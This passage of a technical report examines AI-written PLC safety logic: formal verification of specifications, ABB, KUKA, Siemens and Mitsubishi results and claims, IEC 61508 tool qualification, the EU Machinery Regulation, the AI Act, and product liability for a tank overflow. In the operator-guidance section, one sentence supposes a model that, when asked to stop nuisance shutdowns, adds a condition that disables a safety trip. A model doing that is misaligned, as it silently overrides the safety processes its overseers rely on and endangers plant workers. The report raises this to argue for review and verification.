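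Learning properties from recordings of a working plant, instead of writing them by hand, can produce properties that are too weak or too strict. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) surveys methods that learn formulas from examples of good and bad behaviour. With only good examples, the shortest formula that fits is "true", which allows everything. Some methods look for the strictest formula of a given size instead, but it may forbid safe behaviour that is missing from the recordings. Examples of bad behaviour would help, and engineers could produce some in a simulation, since overfilling a real reactor to collect them would be unsafe.

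**Vacuity checks.** A property of the form "if A, then B" holds vacuously if A never happens. For example, `AG( (V ∧ H) → Alarm )` holds vacuously once the fill-valve program is correct, because the valve is never open at the end of a scan in which the high-level signal is on. A vacuity check uses the model checker to test whether A can happen and warns the engineer if it can't. The check takes little computation, and it found vacuous proofs in both the ESBMC-PLC benchmark and *PLCWorld*. It would not find the broken wire, because the properties in that case are not vacuous.

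**Mutation of the program.** An engineer can also test a set of properties by damaging a correct program on purpose and seeing whether any property fails. The table shows four such changes to the fill-valve program, each tested against the original safety property and the progress property:

| Change | Safety property | Progress property |
|---|---|---|
| Start command moved to the end | fails | holds |
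| `OR` replaced by `AND` in the stop condition | fails | holds |
| Start command deleted | holds | fails |
| Valve opens without waiting for start | holds | holds |

Neither property catches the last change. With it, the valve opens by itself as soon as the level drops. This exposes a missing requirement, that a closed valve may open only in a scan in which someone presses start:

```
AG( ¬V → AX( V → S ) )
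```

When Dantas and colleagues planted errors in two benchmark programs to test their translator, the safety properties missed 29 of the 40 changes that altered what a program did. Some of the 29 may have been harmless, and a person has to judge whether each one was.

Changing only the program does not test the assumptions about the plant. To test them, the engineer can add the tank to the model and fix the sensor signals at on or off, one at a time. With `HighLevel` fixed at off, the checker would find the overflow if someone had written a property about the tank and not just the signal.

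The toolchain from Andresel and colleagues checks requirements for consistency. A solver searches for a run that satisfies all of them, and if none exists, the tool identifies which ones conflict.

This test would not find the conflict between progress and sensor faults in the fill-valve specification, because a run in which the sensor never fails satisfies both formulas. Finding it takes a stronger test, called realizability, which checks whether some program could satisfy all the formulas for every possible sequence of inputs. No program can, because the formulas conflict when the inputs "start pressed" and "sensor faulty" occur in the same scan.

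**Patterns and property libraries.** Of these remedies, fixed structures have the clearest measured effect on translation. In tests by Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o already found 98.5% of the basic facts in the requirements but often combined them wrongly. When a model filled in a fixed structure and ordinary rules wrote the formula, accuracy rose from 44% to 88%. This supports the approach of PLCverif and FRET, in which an engineer or a model fills in the meaning and the tool writes the formula.

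People could also use a library of finished properties to catch requirements they tend to forget. Tu and colleagues gave their AI system a checklist that works similarly, but they measured its effect on programs, not specifications.

Reused properties carry assumptions from the system they were written for. "If the sensor is faulty, close the valve" is right for the fill valve, but closing the valve on a reactor's cooling-water line could cause an accident. A verifier would prove the property in either case without flagging the problem.

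## Reports from engineering projects that use AI-written logic

Engineers reuse finished function blocks as well as finished properties, and the automation company ABB uses this practice to limit the mistakes a language model can make. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes an ABB system that reads control narratives and produces function block diagrams. The language model picks the blocks from a tested library rather than writing them. The library has blocks for jobs such as reading a sensor, running a pump or holding a flow at its set point. The model also chooses a control strategy from a fixed list, connects the blocks and fills in settings such as alarm limits. Ordinary code then lays out the diagram.

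One narrative describes a reactor in a fertiliser plant, where acid may flow in only while the level is between 20% and 90%. The model used a controller that keeps two inflows in proportion, set the level alarms to 20 and 90, and added `OR` and `NOT` functions for the interlock. The diagram has 11 function blocks and 32 connections.

A model that doesn't write the inside of controller blocks can't introduce errors there, but it can still connect a correct block to the wrong signal or make mistakes in the logic it writes between blocks.

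### What ABB's 97% covers

The ten plants in ABB's published test are not real ones. Customers' narratives are confidential, so the team had a language model write ten new ones from textbook descriptions and plant drawings, and control engineers checked them. They cover plants such as a refinery, a paper mill and a sewage works, and have 65 sections in all. GPT-5 produced a diagram for each section, and scripts compared it with a reference diagram that experts had reviewed:

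| What the scripts compared | Correct |
|---|---|
| Choice of control strategy | 100% |
| Function blocks for that strategy | 99.6% |
| Connections for that strategy | 98.6% |
| Alarm settings | 97.1% (168 of 173) |

In the five alarm errors, the model either missed a value in the narrative or made one up.

The scores exclude the Boolean expressions, timers and arithmetic between the blocks, which Koziolek and colleagues call "glue logic", because engineers can write it correctly in many ways. The model got 204 strategy connections right, about three per diagram, whereas the reference diagrams have up to 68 connections each. Much of the interlock logic is unscored, including the `OR` and `NOT` functions in the reactor diagram.

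Koziolek and colleagues did look at that part and report that the model turned sentences about interlocks into correct Boolean expressions. They also found that some safety features, such as permitted ranges, were hard to build with the simplified test library. In those cases the model improvised its own logic or left the feature out. Leaving a feature out would not necessarily lower any of the four scores.

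Nobody ran the diagrams against a simulated plant. For safety, Koziolek and colleagues rely on the tested blocks, the model's limited choices, and the simulation and factory tests that normally follow. Tu and colleagues ran AI-written programs for 65 plant sections from the same ten narratives, and even the best set-up matched only about 65% of the reference outputs. This suggests that a high score for connections is a poor predictor of behaviour, though it doesn't refute ABB's figures, because the programs came from other AI systems and were compared with other reference programs.

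ABB also tried the system on real projects, including a desalination plant and an asphalt works. Koziolek and colleagues report the same quality for self-contained sections with a single control strategy, but give no figures. The system does not yet handle sequences such as start-up and shutdown.

### The 95% saving

To estimate the time saved, ABB's researchers first estimated how long a diagram takes to review. They allowed a fixed time for each element, such as one minute per connection, which gave a median of 42.8 minutes per section. They then assumed that drawing the diagram by hand takes two to three times as long, or 86 to 128 minutes. With the AI system, they counted only five minutes, for fixing errors that the programming software can flag, which gives a time saving of 94% to 96%.

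This calculation leaves out the review for correct behaviour, on the grounds that engineers have to do it either way. Adding 42.8 minutes to both sides changes the result considerably:

| | By hand | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the review | 86–128 min | 5 min | 94–96% |
| With the review | 128–171 min | 48 min | 63–72% |
| With an AI review that takes twice as long | 128–171 min | 91 min | 29–47% |

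The last row is hypothetical, but it shows how much the result depends on a quantity that ABB did not measure. Even the first row uses assumed times. People have nonetheless started to cite the figure without its conditions. Kersting and Benndorf, for example, cite it as a 94–96% reduction in engineering effort and don't mention the missing review.

### Use at KUKA and Mitsubishi Electric

KUKA has used SemaPLC in actual projects. A typical custom project there takes about one person-month of PLC programming and debugging. Tu and colleagues report that SemaPLC cut development time by an average of 45%, which would save roughly nine working days on a typical project.

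This figure is better evidence of usefulness than ABB's estimate because it comes from real work, but it is based on internal reports from a company that helped develop the tool. Tu and colleagues do not say how many projects they averaged, how they worked out the time each would have taken without AI, or how many errors engineers found afterwards.

One engineer said that a customer asked for a complete set of PLC programs the day before a holiday, with on-site commissioning straight after the break. The team had expected to work overtime but finished the code in a day. Commissioning had not yet happened when the engineer told it, so the story shows how fast the team wrote the programs but not whether they worked.

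KUKA runs the language models on its own computers to keep project data inside the company. Mitsubishi Electric and the research institute Fraunhofer had the same concern when they developed an assistant for Mitsubishi's controllers. In *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents*, Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf (2025) gave each of eight set-ups 100 requests and recorded how many programs compiled. The best local set-up was a small model that the team had trained on programs known to compile. It reached 86% with excerpts from the manuals, compared with 73% for GPT-4.1 with excerpts and 38% for GPT-4.1 without them.

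Engineers still preferred GPT-4.1. It explained and structured its programs better, while the small model often wrote incoherent logic or used functions wrongly. Some of the small model's programs contained empty arrays that did nothing but caused no compiler error. A company that chose an assistant by compile rate would have picked the small model.

Kersting and colleagues describe the users' opinions but give no scores, and they did not test whether the programs fulfilled the requests. They require a qualified engineer to review all generated code before deployment. A model's explanations of its code make this review easier, but a fluent explanation might also make a wrong program more convincing.

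The assistant that Kersting and Benndorf presented in 2026 can also load programs onto the controller. It has four levels of access: giving advice, writing code, compiling it and deploying it. The engineer has to start each compilation and deployment. In their example, an engineer asks for a sequence of coloured discs on the small sorting machine, compiles the program, changes it, compiles it again and sends it to the controller.

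The four levels do not include a simulation or a formal check, so once the code compiles, the engineer's own reading of it is the only check before it runs the machine. That may be acceptable for a demonstration machine, but a press or a reactor would need at least one more level. Kersting and Benndorf have so far shown the assistant only on this machine and plan a quantitative evaluation.

### What the manufacturers promise and permit

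Siemens launched a commercial assistant, the Eigen Engineering Agent, in April 2026. ProcessOnline's *Siemens launches purpose-built AI agent for automation engineering* (2026) repeats the company's claim that the agent meets industrial standards for correctness, safety and reliability. Siemens' product page, *Eigen Engineering Agent*, lists uses such as writing ST and ladder programs, generating tests, fixing compiler errors, and configuring drives and networks.

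Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work* says that more than 100 companies in 19 countries use the Eigen Engineering Agent. It claims that work goes two to five times faster and that "overall solution quality" improves by up to 80%, but it doesn't define quality or explain how it was measured. It also says that engineers now review output instead of building from scratch. Siemens Xcelerator Community's *Meet Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026) goes further and promises "No manual rework".

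The contract is more cautious. Siemens' *Artificial Intelligence Terms* (August 2026) makes customers responsible for reviewing the output for accuracy, completeness and suitability before they rely on it. The previous version, *Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use* (September 2025), which was still on the company's British website in November 2026, disclaims any warranty for the output. It also says that the AI services are not intended for high-risk applications as defined in the EU's AI Act, and that customers who plan such a use must notify Siemens. The August version has no such clause.

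Neither version mentions safety programs. The older clause may not cover them either, because the assistant only drafts the program, and the finished program is what protects people. The product page doesn't address the question. Antomatix's *Siemens engineering Copilot*, a trainer's summary of the manual for an earlier Siemens assistant, mentions a reminder to check generated code for safety before using it on a real machine. This reminder places a condition on use but doesn't exclude safety programs.

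Schneider Electric also gives no method for its claim that its assistant can reduce development time by "up to 30–50%". The assistant generates, explains and tests PLC code using the company's validated libraries, and Schneider Electric calls human supervision essential. The company does not say in its article whether engineers may use the assistant for safety programs. Engineers would have to ask the manufacturer whether they may use either company's assistant to draft an interlock.

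### What a reviewer can catch

ABB, KUKA, Mitsubishi Electric, Siemens and Schneider Electric all leave the final judgement to an engineer, but none of these reports measures how many errors engineers miss in AI-written code. The human-written programs at CERN give some reason for caution. The restart logic was missing parentheses, and although the error was visible in a five-line excerpt, nobody had noticed it before the model checker found it.

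Reviewing can be harder than it looks even for a single line. For a test of the Eigen Engineering Agent, the trainer behind Antomatix's *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent* planted this fault in a conveyor program:

```
Run := Start AND Stop;
```

The trainer intended `Start AND NOT Stop`. But with the common wiring, in which the stop signal is on until somebody presses the button, the planted line is correct, and the trainer's version would run the conveyor only while somebody held down both buttons. A reviewer can't tell which version is right without the wiring diagram.

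ABB's allowance of a minute per connection is probably enough to check that a line leads to the right block, but it may not be enough to work out what an interlock does in every combination of inputs. Even the fill valve had 16 combinations. The engineer also reviews the program instead of writing it. Someone who writes a program has to decide what each signal means, while a reviewer can accept the program's interpretation without noticing that there was a choice.

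Schneider Electric has experts review AI-written logic and feed their corrections into a shared repository to improve later output. If reviewers miss an error, such as a faulty interlock, it might spread to other projects through the repository.

Researchers could measure all this fairly cheaply. They could give practising engineers a mix of AI-written and human-written programs with known errors, without saying which is which, and record what the engineers find and how long they take. Running a model checker on the same programs would show whether it finds the errors that the engineers miss or mostly the same ones they find.

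### Time saved and safety

The time savings do provide a little information about errors. KUKA's person-month includes debugging, so if the AI-written programs had been full of obvious faults, fixing them would have used up much of the time saved. But debugging mostly exposes faults in the parts of a program that run every day. A fault in a trip that should act once in ten years adds no time to the project, so it would not change the 45% figure.

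Accident records would be a more direct measure, but the project reports do not cover how the programs performed in operation. Even a complete list of accidents would not show which ones involved AI-written logic, because a saved program does not normally show who wrote each line. An investigator would also need a record of what the engineer asked the model and what it returned. According to Antomatix, Siemens's earlier assistant could keep one, but only if the user switched on chat logging. Plants that use AI-written logic could routinely keep such records and note who reviewed each change.

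The effect of faster programming on plant safety also depends on how the team uses the time it saves. If KUKA's engineers used two of the nine days they save to model check the interlocks, they could still finish a week earlier and would have checked the program more thoroughly than before. If they instead started the next project nine days sooner, the same reviewers would have nearly twice as much new code to read each month.

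## What safety standards and machinery law require before start-up

Before starting a plant with AI-written safety logic, an engineer has to convince someone else, usually an independent assessor working from international standards, that the logic will protect people. In the EU, the engineer may also have to convince a public authority that enforces machinery law. The current edition of the main standard, IEC 61508, dates from 2010, before language models wrote control programs, so engineers have to work out for themselves how the standard applies to such programs.

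Suppose a language model wrote the safety logic for the IEC's pressure vessel example. The safety function has to open a valve within 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, and it must meet SIL 2.

### The software life cycle

IEC divides the work on safety software into phases. This simplified sequence follows the February 2025 draft of the next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025):

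1. The team specifies what the software must do for safety and plans how to validate it.
2. It designs the software, chooses tools and a programming language, and writes the code.
3. It tests the modules separately and then together.
4. It tests the software on the actual controller.
5. It validates the finished system against the safety requirements.
6. An assessor judges whether the system achieves functional safety.

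The team also verifies the result of each phase before building on it. The team first uses the language model at step 2 and must have a written specification by then, so a two-sentence request to a chatbot would not be enough.

Changes to released software follow their own procedure. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2023), a guide for assessors, calls for an authorised request, an analysis of what the change affects, and a return to an earlier phase if it affects safety. This procedure offsets some of the time saved by having a model rewrite a program. If an engineer has the model regenerate the whole vessel program to change one limit, every line may be different and the analysis has to cover all of them, so editing the one line by hand would be less work.

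### Where formal methods stand

IEC 61508 rates techniques for each SIL as recommended (R) or highly recommended (HR). A team that leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission. The table in this section combines ratings from two companies that sell verification tools. The ratings for formal techniques come from Escher Technologies' *Embedded Software Development and Verification to IEC 61508 with Formal Methods*, and those in the last two rows come from LDRA.

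| Activity | Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Formal methods | – | R | R | HR |
| Design | Formal design and refinement | – | R | R | HR |
| Module testing | Formal verification | – | – | R | R |
| Verification | Formal proof | – | R | R | HR |
| Verification | Static analysis | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Verification | Running and testing the code | R | HR | HR | HR |

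For the vessel, an assessor would expect tests and static analysis, which examines code without running it. The team could omit the formal proof without having to justify leaving it out.

The 61508 Association's guide reproduces a scale with three grades of rigour. The lowest is testing based on judgement, the middle is testing against objective targets such as coverage, and the highest is systematic reasoning such as a proof. The lowest grade is the suggested minimum for SIL 1 and SIL 2, so a team that offers a proof for the vessel exceeds it. Escher Technologies points out that suitable formal methods can reduce the amount of module testing. They do not replace validation, which is still done mainly by testing.

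In the chapter *The Use of Formal Methods*, Ladkin objects that the term "formal methods" covers too many techniques to work as a requirement. A company could claim to have used formal methods even if it gave the proof to a summer intern who misread the requirements or proved a design that the team later changed. Ladkin proposes that assessors ask which documents the team compared and what it proved about them.

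IEC's technical specification on these methods, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024), is more exact. It defines an "assurance point" as two pieces of software or documentation and a property that someone can prove about the pair. By this definition, LLM4PLC had an assurance point between the properties and the design but none between the design and the ST code. The specification also assumes that the team starts from formal safety requirements.

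### What class of tool is a language model?

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 sorts development tools into three classes by what an error in the tool could do. The definitions and ordinary examples below come from *IEC 61508*, a presentation by EL-Sayed (2024) for the 61508 Association. The last column applies the definitions to language models.

| Class | What an error in the tool could do | Ordinary example | A language model that |
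|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing to the executable code, even indirectly | Text editor | drafts requirements |
| T2 | Leave a defect undiscovered | Static analysis tool | writes tests or properties |
| T3 | Put a defect into the code | Compiler | writes the control program |

The model that wrote the vessel program belongs in T3. IEC's examples of T1 tools exclude design tools that generate code. This exclusion counts against the argument a supplier might make for T1, that an engineer reads every line before using it, as with text typed into an editor. The 2024 specification defines a code generator as software that turns a specification into a program in a common high-level language. A language model that writes ST from a specification fits that definition, even if the committee had more predictable tools in mind.

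IEC gives requirements tools as an example of T1, which is debatable because a wrong requirement does reach the code indirectly. EL-Sayed criticises the result, which is that nobody has to qualify a T1 tool or analyse its risks, even when its errors could affect safety. A model that drafts requirements could therefore go unassessed, even though HSE traced the largest share of its incidents to the requirements stage.

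For a T3 tool, the 61508 Association lists evidence that a language model could hardly provide:

- **Defined behaviour.** The developer needs documentation that clearly defines what the tool does, and evidence that the tool conforms to it. A compiler's documentation can define which machine instructions are a correct translation of a program. No manual for a language model defines which ST programs are correct answers to a request.
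- **Validation.** The developer has to test the tool and record the results, including failures. This is possible for a language model, but the record would contain many failures, as in CycleBench.
- **Version control.** The developer records the tool's version and settings and must be able to reconstruct any released set of files. Saving the generated program solves most of this, whereas repeating the request might not.
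- **Requalification.** Every new version needs qualifying again. A company that hosts a model may replace it several times during one plant project.

A record of successful use can serve as part of the evidence, but it takes a great deal of running time. EL-Sayed shows how much for software in general. If a program fails on average once in T hours, the probability that it fails at least once in t hours is:

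```
P = 1 − e^(−t/T)
```

A T of one million hours is the strict end of the SIL 1 band for functions in frequent use. To be 95% confident that T is at least that long (P = 0.95), engineers need t ≈ 3T, or 3 million hours without a failure, which is about 340 years. A hundred plants running the same function block could collect those hours in under four years. A newly generated program has no operating hours, which favours ABB's approach of having the model connect existing blocks.

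### Whether a verifier downstream eases the demand

Under the 2010 edition, a verifier helps but doesn't change the tool's class. The 61508 Association accepts checking a tool's output, or using a second, different tool, as protection against the tool's failures. According to EL-Sayed's summary, the clause also calls for effective measures to control failures that a faulty tool causes. For the vessel, a team could admit that it can't show the language model conforms to a specification, and offer the verifier's proof and the test results as those measures. The assessor would then have to decide whether they are enough.

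The draft of the third edition makes the trade explicit. As EL-Sayed described it in November 2024, the confidence that a tool needs depends on whether it can introduce errors or only miss them, on how much safety depends on it, and on whether something else catches its errors. These are the required levels for a tool that generates code, where 4 is the most demanding:

| Safety impact, graded 1 to 4 | Errors caught on the tool's own output | Errors caught on something made from it | No such check |
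|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | none | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

If the grades correspond to SILs, a language model that wrote the vessel program with no check on its output would need level 2. Tests on the compiled program would reduce this to level 1, and a verifier that reads the ST text would remove the requirement. At grade 3, the verifier would lower the requirement from level 3 to level 1. This reduction is large because level 3 strongly calls for evidence that the tool's makers specified and verified it in a way that avoids systematic faults, while level 1 mostly calls for a plan and user documentation.

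Having a verifier isn't enough for a team to claim the first column, though. That column applies only if the check catches the errors the tool can introduce, so the team would have to show that the properties it verifies cover those errors, including errors in how the valve resets. The vessel's 2-second limit is another difficulty, because verifiers sometimes can't reach a result on programs with timers.

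There must also be grounds for confidence in the verifier, because it can miss errors even though it cannot introduce them. In EL-Sayed's table, such a tool needs level 1 at grade 2 and level 2 at grade 3 if nothing else checks it.

### Process plants and machines

Engineers who program a vessel trip rarely apply IEC 61508 directly. The manufacturer of a safety PLC has the controller assessed against it, and the engineers follow the standard for their own industry, such as IEC 61511 for process plants or IEC 62061 for machines. According to the 61508 Association, engineers can take this easier route only if they write the program in a restricted language, either one where the user just sets parameters or a "limited variability language". Anyone who writes the application in a general language such as C or Ada has to meet IEC 61508 in full.

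Ladder and function block diagrams are the usual examples of limited variability languages. ST is less clear-cut because its loops and arrays bring it closer to a general language, and how it is classified depends largely on which features the safety PLC's manufacturer allows. The models did better in ST than in function block diagrams, so choosing ST for AI-written code may mean the plant has more to prove.

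IEC 61511 emphasizes the safety requirements specification. For the vessel, the specification would have to state the valve's safe position, the pressure limit, the response time, how operators reset the trip and what happens when the sensor fails. A language model would otherwise have to guess these details. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues note that IEC 61511 recommends formal methods for specifying requirements, so writing them as formulas would help both the assessor and the verifier.

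An assessment also has to take place before the hazard is present, in practice before start-up, and at least one senior member of the assessment team must come from outside the design team. IEC 61508 grades this independence:

| SIL | Who should assess the software, at minimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | An independent person |
| 2 | An independent person or department |
| 3 | An independent department or organisation |
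| 4 | An independent organisation |

Where the table gives two options, the stricter one suits new technology and designs the team has little experience with. An AI-written trip seems to count as new technology, so an independent department is the safer choice for the vessel. The GSI project went further and had a separate team verify the program. A second language model can't fill the role, because IEC specifies a person, a department or an organisation.

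Machine builders can choose between IEC 62061 and ISO 13849, which grades safety functions by "performance levels" instead of SILs. LDRA reports that the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1 refers developers to IEC 61508 for software in the most demanding applications. IEC (2021) lists a functional safety plan among the additions in the 2021 edition of IEC 62061. The plan would be a natural place to record which parts of the program a model wrote and who checked them.

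### The next edition

The third edition of the software part of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. IEC (2026) lists voting as closed on 13 November 2026 and the document as still in development. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The changes include clearer requirements on formal methods, with references to the 2024 specification, and a new annex on development tools.

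In the foreword to the 2025 draft, IEC limits all requirements on AI to references to outside guidance. The draft's scope, published by BSI, the British standards body, covers software "used to develop a safety-related system" and refers readers to two ISO/IEC documents for AI.

One of them, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024), covers the use of AI to design and develop safety functions. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC is preparing a successor series, TS 22440, which BSI says will cover AI that helps "design, develop and verify" safety functions. This series comes closest to addressing AI-written trips, but it is not complete. According to ISO/IEC, comments on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

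### The EU Machinery Regulation

A company needs a different kind of evidence to sell a machine in the EU. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and is due to apply from January 2027. Pressure vessels come mainly under other legislation, so the saw that must not start while its guard is open is a better example here.

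The saw's manufacturer has to compile a technical file with the risk assessment, drawings, test results and a list of the standards used, and keep it for at least ten years. If authorities make a reasoned request for the source code or programming logic of the safety software because they need it to check conformity, the manufacturer must provide it. The saved ST program would satisfy such a request. The regulation does not require the manufacturer to state who or what wrote the program, so the file need not contain the prompts.

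Software can be a safety component, so a guard-interlock function block sold separately needs its own conformity assessment, whether a person or a model wrote it. Under the safety requirements, errors in the control logic must not lead to a hazardous situation, and the machine must keep for five years a log of safety software versions uploaded after its sale.

Manufacturers may assess the conformity of most machinery themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists third-party assessment as compulsory for some exceptions, including "safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Does an AI-written interlock belong to this category?

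On a plain reading, it does not. The interlock's stored values change from scan to scan, but the rule that computes them stays the same until somebody loads a new program. The saw contains no machine-learning system, although one wrote the rule.

Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, reads "self-evolving" more broadly. It argues that a trained model counts even if it has stopped learning, because its behaviour evolved during training and remains hard to predict. That reading would cover a neural network that detects fingers near the blade. It still wouldn't cover the interlock, whose few lines an engineer can read and whose behaviour a model checker can search completely. Including the interlock would require arguing that anything a trained model produces is unpredictable because the model is, which goes well beyond the consultancy's claim.

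The answer could change if a factory let an AI agent rewrite the interlock while the saw was in use, because the safety function as a whole would then evolve through machine learning, even though each version was fixed. A factory that changes the logic in a way the manufacturer did not foresee may take on the manufacturer's duties if the change creates a new hazard or raises a risk enough to need new protection.

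### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act places heavier duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including some that serve as safety components. In July 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed when these duties apply. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI systems embedded in products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body that follows workplace safety standards.

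The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that the AI Act no longer applies directly to products under the Machinery Regulation. Instead, the European Commission can add requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation. The saw's manufacturer therefore has to watch for those additions rather than the 2028 date.

The Act can still apply outside machinery, because Annex III includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. If a waterworks installs an AI-written trip that stops a pump, the trip is a safety component, but it falls under the Act only if it is also an AI system. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. A fixed ST program follows rules without inferring anything, so it should fall outside the Act.

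The fixed program is probably not high-risk under the Act, though it would help if the Commission confirmed this. The Act's recitals exclude systems whose rules are "defined solely by natural persons", and a lawyer could argue that this exclusion does not apply because a language model defined some of the rules in this trip. But losing the exclusion would not make the program capable of inference, which the Act's definition of an AI system requires. According to the European Parliament, the omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component to AI systems likely to have a negative impact. Siemens's older contract terms exclude high-risk uses, so whether they allow this program also depends on whether it is high-risk.

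### Guidance for operators

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC is advice, not law, but agencies from seven countries put their names to it, including the US National Security Agency and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Its warning against letting language models make safety decisions does not clearly cover fixed trip logic that a model drafted but does not run.

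In their introduction, the agencies name two dangers of AI in plants. One is that models of a process drift from reality over time. A fixed program cannot drift this way, although the plant around it may change. The other is that AI may bypass safety processes. This can happen when code is drafted, for instance if a model asked to stop nuisance shutdowns adds a condition that disables the trip. An operator could follow the spirit of the guidance by having a named engineer approve every limit, override and reset condition in the generated code.

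### Is the silence about AI authorship a problem?

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act contain no special rule for AI-written control logic that stays fixed once written. One can defend this neutrality, because a wrong trip is equally dangerous whether a person or an AI wrote it, and the tool classes already depend on what an error could do rather than on how the tool works. In the 2025 draft, IEC describes its framework as conceived "with a rapidly developing technology in mind". A special rule for AI might also push engineers to hide their use of it, or require extra paperwork for a four-line interlock that a verifier can prove correct in a second.

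The argument for calling it a gap starts with Ladkin's point that the standards mostly regulate how developers work, because nobody can directly measure the failure rate of most safety software. In his view, nobody has reliably shown that the development process determines the quality of the software, even for human teams. The link is weaker still for a language model, because it has no professional record for assessors to ask about.

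Neutrality works well where the evidence concerns the program itself, as a proof does, but badly where it concerns the author or the working method, and the standards rely on that second kind of evidence most at the lower SILs. At SIL 1, a team could have a model write both the requirements and the program, test the result by judgement and offer no formal proof, and the missing proof would not count as an omission under the tables. The T3 rules should stop an assessor from accepting this without questions, but only if someone tells the assessor that a model wrote the code. A plant could require that disclosure in its contracts now, without waiting for TS 22440, and ask for model checking of AI-written trips at every SIL. Meeting the standards may also help a company in court, but it does not establish that the trip works.

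## Who is liable when verified logic causes harm

Suppose a company in the EU buys an automatic filling station for hot syrup in 2027. A system integrator designs the station and has a language model write the program for the fill valve. The integrator's engineer writes the properties, a verifier proves all of them, and an independent assessor approves the result. Two years later, the wire from the float switch breaks. The `HighLevel` signal stays off, the valve stays open, and syrup overflows the tank and burns a worker.

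The proof was valid but, as in the earlier broken-wire example, it assumed that the sensor circuit worked. Suppose the worker's injury comes to €500,000 in medical care, lost earnings and pain, the syrup was worth €80,000, and the plant loses €300,000 in production while it is shut.

### Product liability in the EU

The worker's best claim is probably product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It explicitly includes software, which settles what Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, describes as a long-disputed question. Applied to the filling station, it treats the parties very differently:

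| Party | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| System integrator | Manufacturer of the station, and liable for the program and sensor circuit inside it |
| Plant operator | Liable as a manufacturer only if it wrote the program itself or substantially modified the station |
| Maker of the AI model | Manufacturer of the model, but liable only if the model itself was defective and caused the injury |
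| Maker of the verifier | The same, but exempt if the verifier is free, open-source software from outside any business |
| Engineer and assessor | Not among the businesses the directive makes liable |

The integrator's liability is the same whether its engineer or a language model wrote the program. If the operator's own staff had used the model instead, the operator would be the program's manufacturer, because the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes firms that make a product for their own use.

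The maker of the AI model is harder to hold liable. *EU*, a notice from the legal news service DataGuidance, says the directive's recitals treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers. But a component must be integrated into the product or connected to it, and the model is neither. It was a tool for making the program, as a lathe is for making a shaft. The worker would have to show that the model was itself a defective product, which is difficult when it wrote what the integrator requested.

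### A defective program that meets its specification

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer's specification is not part of this test, so a proof that the program meets that specification does not establish whether the product is defective.

A court must consider all the circumstances, and several count against the station. Wires break in ordinary use, and the program's behaviour foreseeably depends on the sensor connected to it. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose, and here the tank overflowed despite a protection whose only purpose was to prevent overflow.

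The integrator could reply that the station was sound when it left the workshop and that the wire broke two years later. The directive excuses a manufacturer if the defect probably arose after the sale. But the worker's lawyer would say that the defect was the original design, in which a broken wire gives the same signal as a tank that is not full.

A manufacturer also escapes liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This state-of-the-art defence depends on what could have been known, so it makes no difference that the verifier reported no problem. Fail-safe wiring, as on stop buttons, is long-established practice, so the defence would fail here. Finland excludes the defence altogether, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national laws.

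Component makers have another defence. They are not liable if the defect comes from the design of the whole product or from the instructions they received. Suppose the integrator had bought the program from a small software company and had instructed it to "close the valve when `HighLevel` or `EStop` is on". Both grounds would apply, because the integrator chose the single switch, the wiring and the requirement. The company would have a weaker case if the instruction had been "keep the tank from overflowing" and its own programmer had decided to rely on one signal.

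If a court treated the maker of an AI model as a component maker, the prompt would presumably count as the instructions. A more detailed prompt would then leave less of the design to the model, so the model's maker would bear less of the blame.

### Evidence and presumptions

The worker has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but most of the evidence is in the integrator's files. Once the worker has made a plausible case, the court can order the integrator to disclose relevant evidence it holds. For the filling station, this could include the wiring diagram, the list of properties, the verifier's reports, and the prompts and replies if the integrator saved them. The court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the integrator to present the material in an understandable form, so providing only temporal logic formulas might not be enough.

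If the integrator fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the station was defective. It must do the same if the worker shows either of the following:

- The station breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. If the station counts as machinery, the Machinery Regulation's requirements for control systems could be such a rule.
- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the injury. A tank that keeps filling until it overflows seems to qualify, although the integrator would argue that the wire malfunctioned and the program did not.

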